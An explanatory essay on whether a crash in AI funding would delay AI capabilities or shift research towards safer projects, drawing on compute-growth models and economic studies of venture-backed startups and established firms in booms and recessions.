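# Would an AI Funding Crash Slow Progress or Redirect Research?

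## What a funding crash is, and how it could change speed or direction

A funding crash in artificial intelligence (AI) is a sharp fall in the money available for building and studying AI systems. It may or may not follow a fall in AI companies' share prices. The field has had two such crashes, in the 1970s and the 1980s, which people in the field call "AI winters". The sums are much larger now. As of June, Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $720 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres for AI, according to Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*. By November, investors were selling off AI shares, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

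A crash could delay advanced AI. It could also change what researchers work on and who employs them, even without delaying anything. Telling these effects apart requires some idea of what the money buys.

### What the money buys

AI systems improve because three things grow: the computing power ("compute") that companies use to train, test and run models, the quality of the methods, and the labour of the researchers who improve those methods. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that gives the same ability for less compute.

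*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a system's ability as depending on the product A × C, where C is its training compute and A is a multiplier for the quality of its methods. If a laboratory doubles its training compute in a year and its methods become 3.5 times as efficient, which is roughly the yearly rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, its new model matches one trained with seven times the original compute and the old methods.

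AI developers need compute both to train models and to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only thing money can buy that affects the pace of algorithmic progress. In an appendix, they add human researchers as another input.

Human researchers no longer do all the research, though. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined internal data at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because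 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the estimate is even roughly right, AI running on chips now does part of the research, so a laboratory that loses compute also loses research labour.

### Who pays

Most of the compute belongs to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They first paid for it with profits from older businesses. By June 2025 the largest technology companies were putting a record 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending, meaning spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centres and chips (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *When it all comes crashing down*, 2025). That left little room to increase spending from profits alone. *After the AI Crash*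 (Ramzanali, 2026) puts their combined cash and liquid assets at a little over $350 billion, about half of what they expected to spend in 2026.

Lenders and shareholders have covered more and more of the difference. Alphabet said in June that it was selling $80 billion of new shares, and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 and exceed $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with sound credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This reliance on outside money leaves companies more exposed to a crash, because a company that borrows needs lenders to agree each time, while one that builds from its own profits can ignore market sentiment for years.

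Venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, fund laboratories that do not yet cover their costs. Chip makers and cloud companies also fund them, on a scale that Ramzanali thinks is new. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon are among OpenAI's largest investors and largest suppliers, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one part of it is increasingly likely to spread. Most researchers at the independent laboratories have salaries that depend on these investors.

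Customers pay for a growing share of AI spending, though from a low base. By Ramzanali's figures, OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and Anthropic had $4 billion. Early in 2026, each reported revenue running at about $19 billion a year. J.P. Morgan analysts cited by Ramzanali estimate that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify the next five years of planned building.

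Governments also fund AI, though less directly. About forty American states subsidise data-centre construction, and the National Science Foundation runs a pilot scheme that gives academic researchers access to computing. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) notes that the Pentagon gave contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. The commentary adds that state money plays a larger part in China, which might leave Chinese developers less exposed if private investors pull back.

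### Four degrees of crash

People use "crash" for events that would have quite different effects on research. It helps to separate four.

1. Share prices fall and spending continues.
2. Spending keeps growing, but more slowly.
3. Spending falls.
4. Laboratories fail, or larger companies absorb them.

A fall in share prices alone may not affect research. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022 (Todd 2024, *AI stocks could crash*), and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that hyperscalers can keep building after investors lose heart because their revenues don't swing much with the business cycle. He was less sure in a later exchange with a reader, because companies now borrow for much more of their compute and spend a far larger share of their revenue on capital investment than when he first wrote.

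Share prices can also mislead in the other direction, rising when investors expect companies to build less. On 14 September 2026 Nvidia fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors had begun to favour companies that could profit by cutting their AI spending.

Slower growth in spending can delay AI progress even though it hardly looks like a crash, since budgets still rise every year. That progress has come from compute that multiplies each year, and the effect of a smaller multiple compounds. A laboratory whose compute quadruples every year has sixteen times as much after two years. If its compute only doubles each year, it needs four years to get there, so a model that requires sixteen times the compute arrives two years late.

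A fall in spending takes time to affect compute, because each year's spending adds to a stock of chips that already exists. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips in one year, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the year after, and so owns 7,000. It had planned to buy 8,000 more the following year, but instead buys 2,000, half as many as the year before. It still ends the year with 9,000 chips, an increase of 29%, where the plan would have given 114%. The example ignores improvements in chips, which let the same money buy more compute each year and so reduce the effect of a cut. Todd makes the same point about the industry, saying that past investment has already "baked in" a good deal of growth, so a cut today might not have a noticeable effect for a couple of years.

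Contracts add to the delay, because a company that has promised to buy chips cannot simply stop. The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as the debt they have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The delay would not last long, however. AI chips lose most of their economic value within a few years, as newer ones overtake them and heavy use wears them out, so several years of low investment in a row would shrink the stock of useful chips.

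The cuts would also be uneven. Ramzanali expects hyperscalers to halt construction first at data centres they do not own, lay off staff, and pause spending that brings in no revenue, including research and development. A company could therefore close research groups while keeping most of its chips.

Laboratories that depend on outside money could fail. Todd expects startups without revenue to go first. Ramzanali adds the "neoclouds", smaller firms that borrow to buy chips and rent the computing power to larger ones. Failure could also spread through the guarantees that connect these companies. For example, Google has guaranteed the financing of an $8 billion data centre that two other firms are building for Anthropic, with J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranging the money. If Anthropic faltered, all of them would take a loss.

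Yet the building and its chips would still be there. Somebody would buy them, probably cheaply, and Ramzanali suggests that the government should buy them and run them as a public cloud. A research programme is harder to preserve, because its staff scatter to other employers and a company that absorbs a failed laboratory has no obligation to continue the laboratory's projects.

### Speed and direction

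Here, speed means how soon a stated capability arrives, so a crash slows AI if it delays that arrival. A forecast of the arrival date is called a capability timeline.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, a common measure of AI capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Under the definition in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes.

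The measure has become imprecise for the most capable models. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure as they grow. So if a crash slowed progress modestly, the data might not show it for some time.

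Direction means which approaches researchers try. The most important distinction is between incremental and radical research. Incremental research improves approaches already known to work. For example, a team might filter a language model's training text so the model reaches the same scores with 10% less compute. Radical research pursues approaches that will probably fail but would bring large gains if they succeeded. For example, a team might try to build a system that learns continually from its own trial and error, without starting from a large body of human text.

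A project's cost is a poor guide to whether it is incremental or radical. Training a model ten times larger than the last one can cost billions of dollars and still be incremental, if past results give good reason to expect the gain. Two researchers testing an odd idea on borrowed chips may be doing radical work.

A funding crash can change the speed of AI progress, its direction, both, or neither. If share prices fall but budgets hold, it may change neither. If every laboratory's compute grows more slowly and each keeps its existing priorities, the same systems arrive later. If the leading companies keep their compute but close their exploratory groups to please investors, the next few models arrive on time but research changes direction. If spending falls far enough to close the laboratories pursuing unusual approaches, progress slows and research changes direction.

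A change of direction can also change the speed of progress several years later, because incremental work builds on radical ideas that succeeded. A crash could slow later progress if losing unusual projects prevents a breakthrough, or speed it up if a shortage of compute pushes researchers towards a good idea they had neglected while chips were plentiful.

### Delay, or a change of hands

Some people expect a crash to delay advanced AI because its progress depends on growing inputs. The reader who corresponded with Todd argued that investment and the number of people in the field have been growing exponentially, that this growth feeds compute and algorithmic progress, and that a crash would interrupt both. Most technologies are less sensitive to money. Apple, for example, held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 with no good way to invest it, so a shortage of capital would have done little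 harm to the iPhone.

Whitfill and colleagues quantify the argument. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would stretch the doubling time to fourteen months. Even without a crash, using OpenAI's own projections that compute growth will slow from about 2028, they found that models would manage month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Todd guesses that a 50% fall in AI shares would cause a shorter delay, perhaps a couple of years. He agrees that a deep and lasting fall in compute investment would slow progress a lot, but his point about growth already on the way persuaded his correspondent that a self-reinforcing collapse was less likely.

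The proportional rule depends on compute being the bottleneck, and recent evidence weakens that assumption somewhat. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling of pace at Anthropic came largely from more research labour, with no sign yet that a compute shortage was holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views but not a bottleneck that appears later.

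Others expect that the richest companies would carry on at a somewhat slower pace, and that a crash would mostly change who does the research and what they work on. In Chatham House's commentary, American firms shrink, raise their prices and turn from consumers to defence contracts, while cheaper Chinese models take over much of the world market. The commentary treated a plateau in language models as one likely cause of a crash, which now looks outdated because Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement a year later. But interest rates or disappointing profits could also cause a crash, and companies would face the same pressure to seek reliable government money.

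Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy researcher at Princeton University cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that cheap second-hand chips would let newcomers in, as cheap fibre-optic cable did after the dot-com crash. Fibre lasted for decades, whereas a newcomer with three-year-old chips would be competing against incumbents who can afford the latest ones. If he is right, a crash would concentrate research in fewer companies. Ramzanali also expects the uses of AI in medicine, weather forecasting and materials science to suffer, since companies now fund much of that work and it rarely promises quick profit.

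The effect of a crash on AI progress depends largely on what it makes scarce. If compute is the main constraint, the length of the downturn matters most. A downturn that ends before existing chips become obsolete might delay progress only slightly, while one that outlasts them could delay it by years. If the main constraint is capable teams with unusual ideas, even a short crash could do lasting damage with little drop in total compute, because laboratories that close do not reopen when funding returns.

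## Venture-backed startups in booms and recessions

Startups depend on outside investors, whose funding has risen and fallen many times since the 1970s. Economists have followed thousands of startups through these swings. Their studies are the most direct evidence on whether a funding crash narrows the range of ideas that people try, although few of the startups were much like today's AI laboratories.

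Venture investors usually fund startups in rounds. The earliest rounds, called seed and Series A, let a small team find out whether an idea has promise, and later rounds pay for growth. Most of these investments lose money, and the gains from the few that succeed cover the losses.

### Riskier bets or worse ones

Economists call a market hot when many startups are receiving their first funding and cold when few are. People in the industry have long suspected that hot markets produce bad companies because they attract careless investors. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) points out that high failure rates don't prove this, because bold investors also back many startups that fail. The value of the startups that survive can help distinguish the two explanations. Survivors from booms should be worth more than those from quiet years if booms make investors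 bolder, but not if booms only lower standards.

Ramana Nanda, then at Harvard Business School, and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 American startups to the end of 2010. Each had received its first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. They split those twenty years into three periods and counted a quarter as hot if more startups received their first investment in it than in the median quarter of the same period. Comparing quarters within a period kept the venture industry's growth from making every late quarter look hot. The table gives the main comparison, and its last three rows cover only the startups that went public.

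| | Hot quarters | Cold quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups receiving first funding, per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent over three years | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups from hot quarters were more likely to fail and less likely to go public than those from cold quarters, but the ones that did go public were worth nearly twice as much. Booms still produced more public companies in total because they had more startups. About 21 of the 213 startups from a hot quarter went public (10%), compared with about 12 of the 95 from a cold quarter (13%). Booms also produced four times as many failures, about 68 per quarter against 17.

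These averages could be misleading if hot quarters had more startups in industries where values run high, or if their startups happened to go public when share prices were up. But the pattern held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf ran regressions that compared startups within the same industry and, for values, startups that listed in the same year. Moving from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) to a fairly busy one (the 75th) raised the chance of failure from 20% to 35% and the value at listing by $54 million.

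Hot-market listings might also look better only because a smaller share of startups got that far, leaving the strongest. The table's numbers limit how much this could explain. If the weakest three of thirteen cold-market listings averaging $200 million were worth nothing, the other ten would average $260 million, still well short of the hot-market average of $376 million. A larger group could also produce more extreme winners by luck alone, and a few giants could pull up the average. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimated the effect on the median listed firm and found it was nearly as large.

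The dot-com bubble affects the results more. Excluding startups first funded from 1998 to 2000 shrinks the link between being funded in a busy quarter and failing by more than half, though it does not eliminate it. The link with value at listing stays as strong as before. Much of the extra failure in the sample therefore comes from that one boom, but the higher values at listing do not depend on it.

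### Did investors change, or did the money?

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that the same investors backed startups that failed more often in busy quarters than in quiet ones. They compared each investor's deals in the two kinds of quarter, a technique called investor fixed effects, to check whether the pattern came from a change in who was investing. If newcomers backed the failures while veterans found the big winners, both could increase without anyone taking bolder bets. The increase in failures barely shrank in this comparison. The increase in value at listing shrank by about a quarter, which suggests that changes in who was investing explain part of the effect on successes.

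Investors who had made at least five investments in the previous two years had more valuable successes among the startups they funded in busy quarters. Less experienced investors had a similar increase in failures, but the effect on the value of their successes was too small to distinguish from zero. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect that only the experienced investors made money from their more novel bets.

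Some researchers think investors often cannot tell a good startup from a bad one but can tell a risky one from a safe one, and they cite Google as an example. In early 1999, during the dot-com boom, the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google, although Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search. A partner at Bessemer Ventures had a chance to meet the founders and avoided them. By 2005 Sequoia's stake was worth $4 billion.

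Funding booms may not cause startups to take more risks. An exciting new technology such as the web attracts money and is also risky, so it could produce both a boom and a wave of daring startups on its own. If so, a sudden shortage of money would matter less than the table suggests.

To separate the two, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf needed a source of extra money unrelated to new technology. They used fundraising by leveraged buyout funds, which borrow heavily to buy established companies, often manufacturers, and run them more profitably. Pension funds and university endowments tend to decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, which includes both buyout and venture funds. When they put in more, some of it reaches venture investors whether or not there are better startups to fund. So the researchers used the money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier as what economists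 call an instrument. They used it to predict how many startups would get their first funding, then looked at what happened to startups when the predicted number was high.

The estimated effect on failure rose slightly, and the estimated effect on value at listing more than doubled. Patents and citations also rose with the predicted supply of money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that plentiful money itself pushes investors towards riskier and more novel startups.

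This depends on the assumption, which nobody can fully test, that buyout fundraising does not predict by some other route how risky new ideas or how bold investors will be two years later. Years of cheap credit might violate that assumption by both helping buyout funds raise money and encouraging people to quit safe jobs and start ambitious companies. The results held after also controlling for buyout fundraising at the time of the investment, which helps account for broad trends over time but does not rule out every such route.

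The instrument also captures only booms in which money arrives for reasons unrelated to the technology. An AI funding crash that began with higher interest rates would be the reverse case, so the result should apply fairly well. If investors left because AI products had disappointed them, both funding and perceived opportunities would shrink, and these estimates could not separate their effects on research.

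### Why scarce money hits radical projects hardest

In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) use a formal model of financing risk to explain why the supply of money should change what investors choose. Financing risk is the risk that a sound project fails because later investors have no money for it.

Invented numbers make the idea easier to follow. Suppose a radical project costs 1 to test and has a 10% chance of passing the test. If it passes, it needs 5 more and is then worth 30. A safe project has the same costs and a 90% chance of passing, but is worth only 7.5. An investor can pay in stages, which means spending 1 on the test and spending the other 5 only if the project passes. The expected values are then:

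- Radical: 10% × (30 − 5) − 1 = 1.5
- Safe: 90% × (7.5 − 5) − 1 = 1.25

The radical project is the better investment if later funding is certain. Most of its appeal comes from the option to stop early, which limits the investor's loss to 1 nine times out of ten.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that nobody will have the remaining 5 when the project needs it. With staged funding, the radical project is worth 60% × 10% × 25 − 1 = 0.5, and the safe one 60% × 90% × 2.5 − 1 = 0.35. The investor can avoid this risk by providing all 6 at the start, but then the team will spend the money even if the test fails. Full funding makes the safe project worth 90% × 7.5 − 6 = 0.75 but the radical one 10% × 30 − 6 = −3, because nine of every ten radical projects fail after spending the full 6.

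So the radical project is worth at most 0.5, and an investor who can afford only one would choose the safe project, which is worth 0.75, even though both projects are as good as they were before. In this example, the ranking flips once the chance that funding will be unavailable passes 30%. Above 60%, the radical project is not worth testing, while the safe one is still worth at least 0.75.

Founders like to keep going, so a team may spend the money even after a failed test. A contract could in principle make them return it, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that nobody can write down in advance every result that should end a project, and that a court could not always check which result had occurred. Investors sometimes promise a second payment if a startup reaches a milestone, but these promises rarely cover more than one future round, and clear milestones are hardest to write for the most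 novel work.

Engineers know how to build a coal plant, so investors can commit all the money at the start and ignore what financial markets do next. A refinery for a new biofuel needs a pilot, then a demonstration plant, then a full-scale plant, and it makes sense for investors to see the results of each before paying for the next. The project therefore depends on the state of the market each time it needs more money.

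The invented example assumes that money might go missing, but if a sound project were still worth funding, some investor should fund it. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's formal model, sensible investors may refuse because scarce funding lowers the project's value. Many startups end up being sold to a larger company, and a buyer who knows that a startup cannot raise money elsewhere can offer less. A startup is therefore worth less when investors expect other investors to stay away, which makes staying away the right choice for each of them. The strongest startups get money in any market and the weakest never do, but a startup in between can get funded or die depending on what investors expect of one another.

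In the model, a fund that has set aside money for a startup's second round still decides at that point whether to invest it, and will not if the startup has lost its value. Only an investor who could keep funding the startup indefinitely avoids this problem, because it never depends on other investors. For a startup that needs $5 million per period, at a required return of 10% per period, that means having $50 million available. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf infer that large companies that pay for research out of their own profits should have steadier research programmes than startups do. They also expect that in bad times fewer startups will get money, but those that do will get more relative to what they spend, because their backers want them to last until funding recovers. This fits anecdotes from 2009 of investors who would fund a company only if it took enough money for several years.

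Some of the 2013 results support the model. In busy quarters, investors backed younger startups and, for a first round of a given size, formed slightly smaller groups to share it. This is what we would expect if they worried less about who would fund the next round. The difference in group size is weak support, though, because it is small and the simple averages are almost identical.

Rhodes-Kropf gave a simpler account in an interview with Mayor in *Radical innovation needs a ‘hot market.’ So now what?*. In a hot market, he said, investors fund everything they would have funded before and add more radical projects. If so, a crash would cut funding for the radical projects and leave funding for the safe ones about the same. He advised founders expecting a downturn to raise more money, raise it sooner and spend it carefully, but not to make the project itself more cautious, because a bolder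 competitor would come along.

### What investors stop funding in recessions

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf grouped startups by when their funding began, so their study leaves open what happens to research during the downturn itself. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examines this using venture deals since 1976 and 2.68 million American patents, about 96,000 of them from firms with venture backing at the time.

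In recession months, investors made about 30% fewer early-stage deals, or roughly 76 per month instead of 109. Late-stage deals went from 136 per month to about 131, a difference that could easily be chance. The contrast is less clear in dollars. Early-stage investment fell significantly and late-stage investment did not, but the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant. The finding that recessions hit young startups harder therefore depends on counting deals, which is reasonable here because each early deal is roughly one new team trying something.

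The 30% figure also comes from a simple comparison between recession months and all other months, over four decades in which the venture industry grew enormously, so the exact number is somewhat uncertain. The COVID-19 recession is a cleaner test because it arrived so suddenly. Early-stage deals fell 34%, from an average of 114 per week to 75, while late-stage deals held up much better.

Howell and colleagues then ranked each patent by how often later patents cited it, compared with others in the same technical field from the same month. A patent from an early-stage startup had about a 3% chance of being among the most cited 1% in ordinary times, but only about 2% in recessions. In recessions these patents also became less original, drawing on a narrower range of fields, and cited fewer academic papers, which the researchers treat as a sign of distance from basic science. Patents from late-stage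 startups showed no significant decline on any of these measures.

The quality of startups' patents could fall in a recession because existing startups turn cautious or because different startups are patenting. Howell and colleagues compared each firm's recession patents with its other patents and found no significant decline in quality, so the overall drop came from a change in which firms were patenting. They think investors pick less innovative startups in a recession. But their comparison is also consistent with firms that first patent during a recession being less innovative regardless of when they were funded.

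Several findings suggest that investors' choices are the main cause. Startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession, and so had spare cash, showed no measurable drop in patent quality, while other early-stage startups did. That estimate is imprecise, though, and its margin of error includes a decline as large as the others'. Investors also turned towards companies they had already backed, and the share of deals led by a previous investor in the same company rose from 23% to about 26.5%. The mix of industries receiving venture money changed little, although one might expect biotechnology to lose less than consumer businesses in a recession because demand for new drugs hardly depends on the business cycle. In early 2020, the fall in an industry's share prices had almost no correlation with the fall in its early-stage venture deals, across 139 industries.

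In a survey of more than 1,000 venture investors about COVID-19, the average respondent reported slowing their investment pace by 29%. About 44% said their main reason was to save money or to focus on startups closer to profit.

Howell and colleagues' revised paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the swings in highly innovative patents to early-stage deals in startup hubs. Investors in hubs make the most innovative bets in booms, and in downturns they are more likely to move their early-stage money to less innovative firms that are closer to profit. This matters for AI because venture money has been concentrating in hubs, above all the San Francisco Bay Area, according to PitchBook's *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (2026).

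AI funding could collapse while the rest of the economy grows. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, a research review by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, treats the forces behind large flows of venture money as related to the business cycle and the stock market but distinct from them. Recessions also weaken demand and make customers nervous, so the drop in early-stage deals measured by Howell and colleagues reflects these problems as well as scarce money. Howell and colleagues argue that scarce money mattered most, but they do not claim that it was the only cause.

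### What happens to the people

Researchers who join startups in a boom also carry some of the risk. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, matched 39,000 American startups to the online career profiles of more than 700,000 graduates who worked for them between 2003 and 2018. To isolate the supply of money, she predicted investment in each local market (one industry in one metropolitan area) from what its usual investors were doing in the rest of the country. Her instrument differs from buyout fundraising and her data are newer, but she also found that startups first funded in hot markets fail more often.

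When venture investment in a local market doubled, startup employment there grew by 39%, and the number of people leaving startups grew by 44%. Someone who joined a startup in a market with twice the funding was 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. Two years after joining, people in better-funded markets were also less likely to be working at any startup or at one of the technology giants that venture investors had once backed, so they were not just moving between such companies.

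The lasting harm to careers fell mostly on technical staff. Five years after joining startups when local funding had doubled, scientists and engineers were about nine months behind in seniority. People in business and management roles fell behind much less. The setbacks were larger in occupations where skills are tied to a particular generation of technology. This fits the idea that an engineer who spends three years on a failed approach has learned things that few other employers need.

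Bai's results concern careers and don't show which ideas survive, but they suggest one reason radical research may recover slowly after a crash. The people who know an unusual approach best may end up in jobs outside venture-backed companies, and graduates who see this may be less willing to work on that approach.

### How far this applies to AI laboratories

These studies have limits even for ordinary startups. Patents record only part of a startup's research, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge. Two in five of the startups that went public had filed no patent in the three years after their first funding, and the researchers did not match startups that stayed private or failed to patents at all. The 2013 paper therefore does not show whether the startups that failed had been working on more original ideas, which would be the most useful evidence about radical research. Howell and colleagues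 avoid this problem by including every venture-backed firm with a patent, whether or not it succeeded.

Citations also measure an invention's influence, which is not quite the same as how radical it is. A modest improvement to a fashionable technology can collect many citations because so many other firms are working on related technology. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared firms within seven broad industries, so some of the extra citations in hot markets may reflect crowded fields. Howell and colleagues made their comparison within narrow technical fields and single months, which makes it less prone to this problem. For AI, both approaches miss a good deal because much of the important work appears in papers or software, or stays secret.

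Lerner and Nanda (2020) argue in *Venture Capital’s Role in Financing Innovation* that only a narrow band of innovations suits venture investors. What happens to startups is therefore a poor guide to research that governments, universities and established companies fund.

The present boom also looks different from the ones in these studies. Venture investors put about $340 billion into startups in 2025, at least $100 billion more than in any of the previous three years, according to *AI Firms Drove Venture Capital Bounceback in 2025* (Lerner, 2026). But PitchBook's analysts found in *2026 Global VC Ecosystem Rankings* (2026) that the money is concentrated in a small group of major companies, most of them linked to AI. The top 1% of deals account for a third of all the money, according to Silicon Valley Bank's market report for the first half of 2026, and the bank's analysts say that multibillion-dollar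 deals carry quite different risks from traditional early-stage investment. Fewer startups are raising venture money for the first time, as Cummings (2026) notes from the same bank's data in *O Startup, Where Are Thou VC?*.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf defined a hot market by the number of startups that receive their first funding. By that measure, 2026 may not be especially hot, even if total investment is large. If investors take more risks when many others are ready to fund the next round, a market with a few huge deals may be funding fewer unusual ideas than its total suggests, in which case a crash would end fewer of them.

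Like the startups in these studies, a leading AI laboratory needs new money repeatedly and cannot raise it all at the start. The amounts are much larger than the startups', whose first rounds averaged $5.5 million in the 2013 sample. In the model, larger amounts increase financing risk, because investors save more by refusing to invest and committing everything in advance costs more. By the rule for escaping that risk, a laboratory that needed $10 billion per year beyond its revenue would require a backer with $100 billion to spare, assuming a 10% return. Only the hyperscalers come close to having that much, and they now rely on lenders themselves.

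In other ways the largest laboratories are more like the late-stage companies whose funding held steady in past recessions. They have customers, and investors who have already put in billions would want to protect that stake. According to Howell and colleagues, late-stage startups do better in downturns because they are more likely to cover their costs and because existing investors support them first. The largest laboratories have that support but do not yet cover their costs, and some of their main investors are also their suppliers, who would suffer in the same crash. The record of late-stage startups is therefore only mildly reassuring.

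The studies provide little evidence about how a laboratory with thousands of staff would change its own research. The mix of ideas in the venture data changes because investors choose different firms, whereas managers in a large laboratory choose between projects. There is evidence that large listed companies move towards exploratory research in recessions, the opposite of what happens among startups.

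The closest match to these startups in AI is a small, new laboratory that investors back for one unusual approach. If AI funding fell sharply, the studies suggest that fewer such laboratories would start, and that the new ones would have less ambitious ideas and a shorter path to profit. Existing laboratories would probably keep to their plans until their money ran out, so the date of their last funding round would matter. A laboratory that had just raised enough money for three years could survive a two-year funding shortage, while one due to raise money in the first bad quarter might close before it had tested its idea.

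## Established companies and individual inventors in recessions

In a downturn, investors back fewer startups, and those they do back are less original. Established companies depend less on investors because they have their own sales. Economists have argued for decades that a slump should make these companies more willing to try new things. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured novelty differently and partly because some companies enter a slump with far more cash than others.

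### Why weak sales could encourage exploration

The idea goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who in 1939 described recessions as times of "creative destruction", when new technologies replace old ones. Later economists explained it through opportunity cost, which is what a company gives up by doing one thing instead of another. An engineer who spends a year on an untried idea isn't improving the current product, which loses the company many sales when demand is strong but far fewer in a recession.

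Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming (2023), in *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle*, apply this argument to a company's choice between exploration (pursuing approaches that are new to the company) and exploitation (refining technology it already knows). An earlier version, *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy* (2019), includes a two-period model of the choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's usual method succeeds half the time and a new one has a 40% chance. If the new method succeeds this year, its chance next year rises to 70%. If it fails, the company goes back to the usual method. A success earns 100 in a good year and 40 in a slump. Next year is equally likely to be either, so a success then earns 70 on average.

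Exploring lowers this year's chance of success by 10 percentage points, which costs the company 10 in a good year but only 4 in a slump. In return, the company has a 40% chance of finding a method that raises next year's chance of success by 20 percentage points. That is worth 40% × 20% × 70 = 5.6, so exploring is worthwhile only in the slump.

The model also predicts that companies short of money will respond less, because they discount the future more heavily in bad times. If this company counted next year's earnings at 60% of their value, perhaps because it might not survive that long, the gain from exploring would fall to about 3.4, and it would keep its usual method even in the slump.

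Manso and colleagues describe how factory managers borrow the research engineers who designed a product when orders surge or a production line starts failing, which delays exploratory work. AI companies make a similar choice with chips, since a chip answering customers' queries cannot run an experiment at the same time. Weak demand could free chips for research at a company that owns them, but a company that rents them might rent fewer instead.

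### Why research spending rises in booms anyway

DuPont's chemists invented neoprene in 1930 and nylon in 1935, during the Great Depression, but companies as a whole spend more on research and development (R&D) when the economy is strong. *Innovation During Challenging Times* (Vukotić, Zubairy and Cascaldi-Garcia, 2025) found a correlation of 0.42 between R&D spending and the ups and downs of national output in American data from 1947 to 2019. Patent applications had no correlation with output.

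The simplest explanation is that companies have more money in booms and can borrow more easily. According to Manso and colleagues, the economist Gadi Barlevy gave another explanation in 2007, that companies fear losing their inventions to rivals. A company that expects to be copied has only a short time to profit from a new product, so it wants to launch when sales are high. This motive would affect even companies with plenty of cash, and it would be strongest where rivals copy fastest.

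According to *Virtue of Bad Times and Financial Market Frictions*, a recession encourages innovation only if it lowers the opportunity cost of innovating by more than it lowers the expected reward. Even then, a shortage of finance can prevent innovation from rising.

### What listed manufacturers did

A company can spend less on research and still change its mix of research topics. Manso and colleagues measured this change by comparing the technology classes that American patent examiners assigned to a company's patents in one year with the classes of its patents from the previous five years. Their exploration score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two distributions, so it is 0 if the mix has not changed and 1 if the company has moved entirely into new classes. A company that had patented only batteries, and then split its patents evenly between batteries and motors, would score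 0.29.

The 2019 version covers 1,893 listed American manufacturers between 1958 and 2008. It compares each company with itself over time and controls for changes in its size, sales and R&D budget. Companies explored more when their industry's output was lower. At those times, a larger share of their patents was also in classes where they had never patented before. The pattern held when Manso and colleagues dropped the years after 1999.

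The effect is small, however. A one-standard-deviation rise in output went with 0.12 to 0.18 standard deviations less exploration, but industries vary so much in size that one standard deviation of output in these data is roughly a fivefold difference. For a more realistic 10% fall in an industry's output, the estimates imply that the average exploration score would rise from 0.40 to about 0.404. The same fall would go with 1 to 2% fewer patents and 1 to 4% less R&D spending. So companies shifted slightly towards fields that were new to them while doing less research overall, and the total amount of exploration may not have grown.

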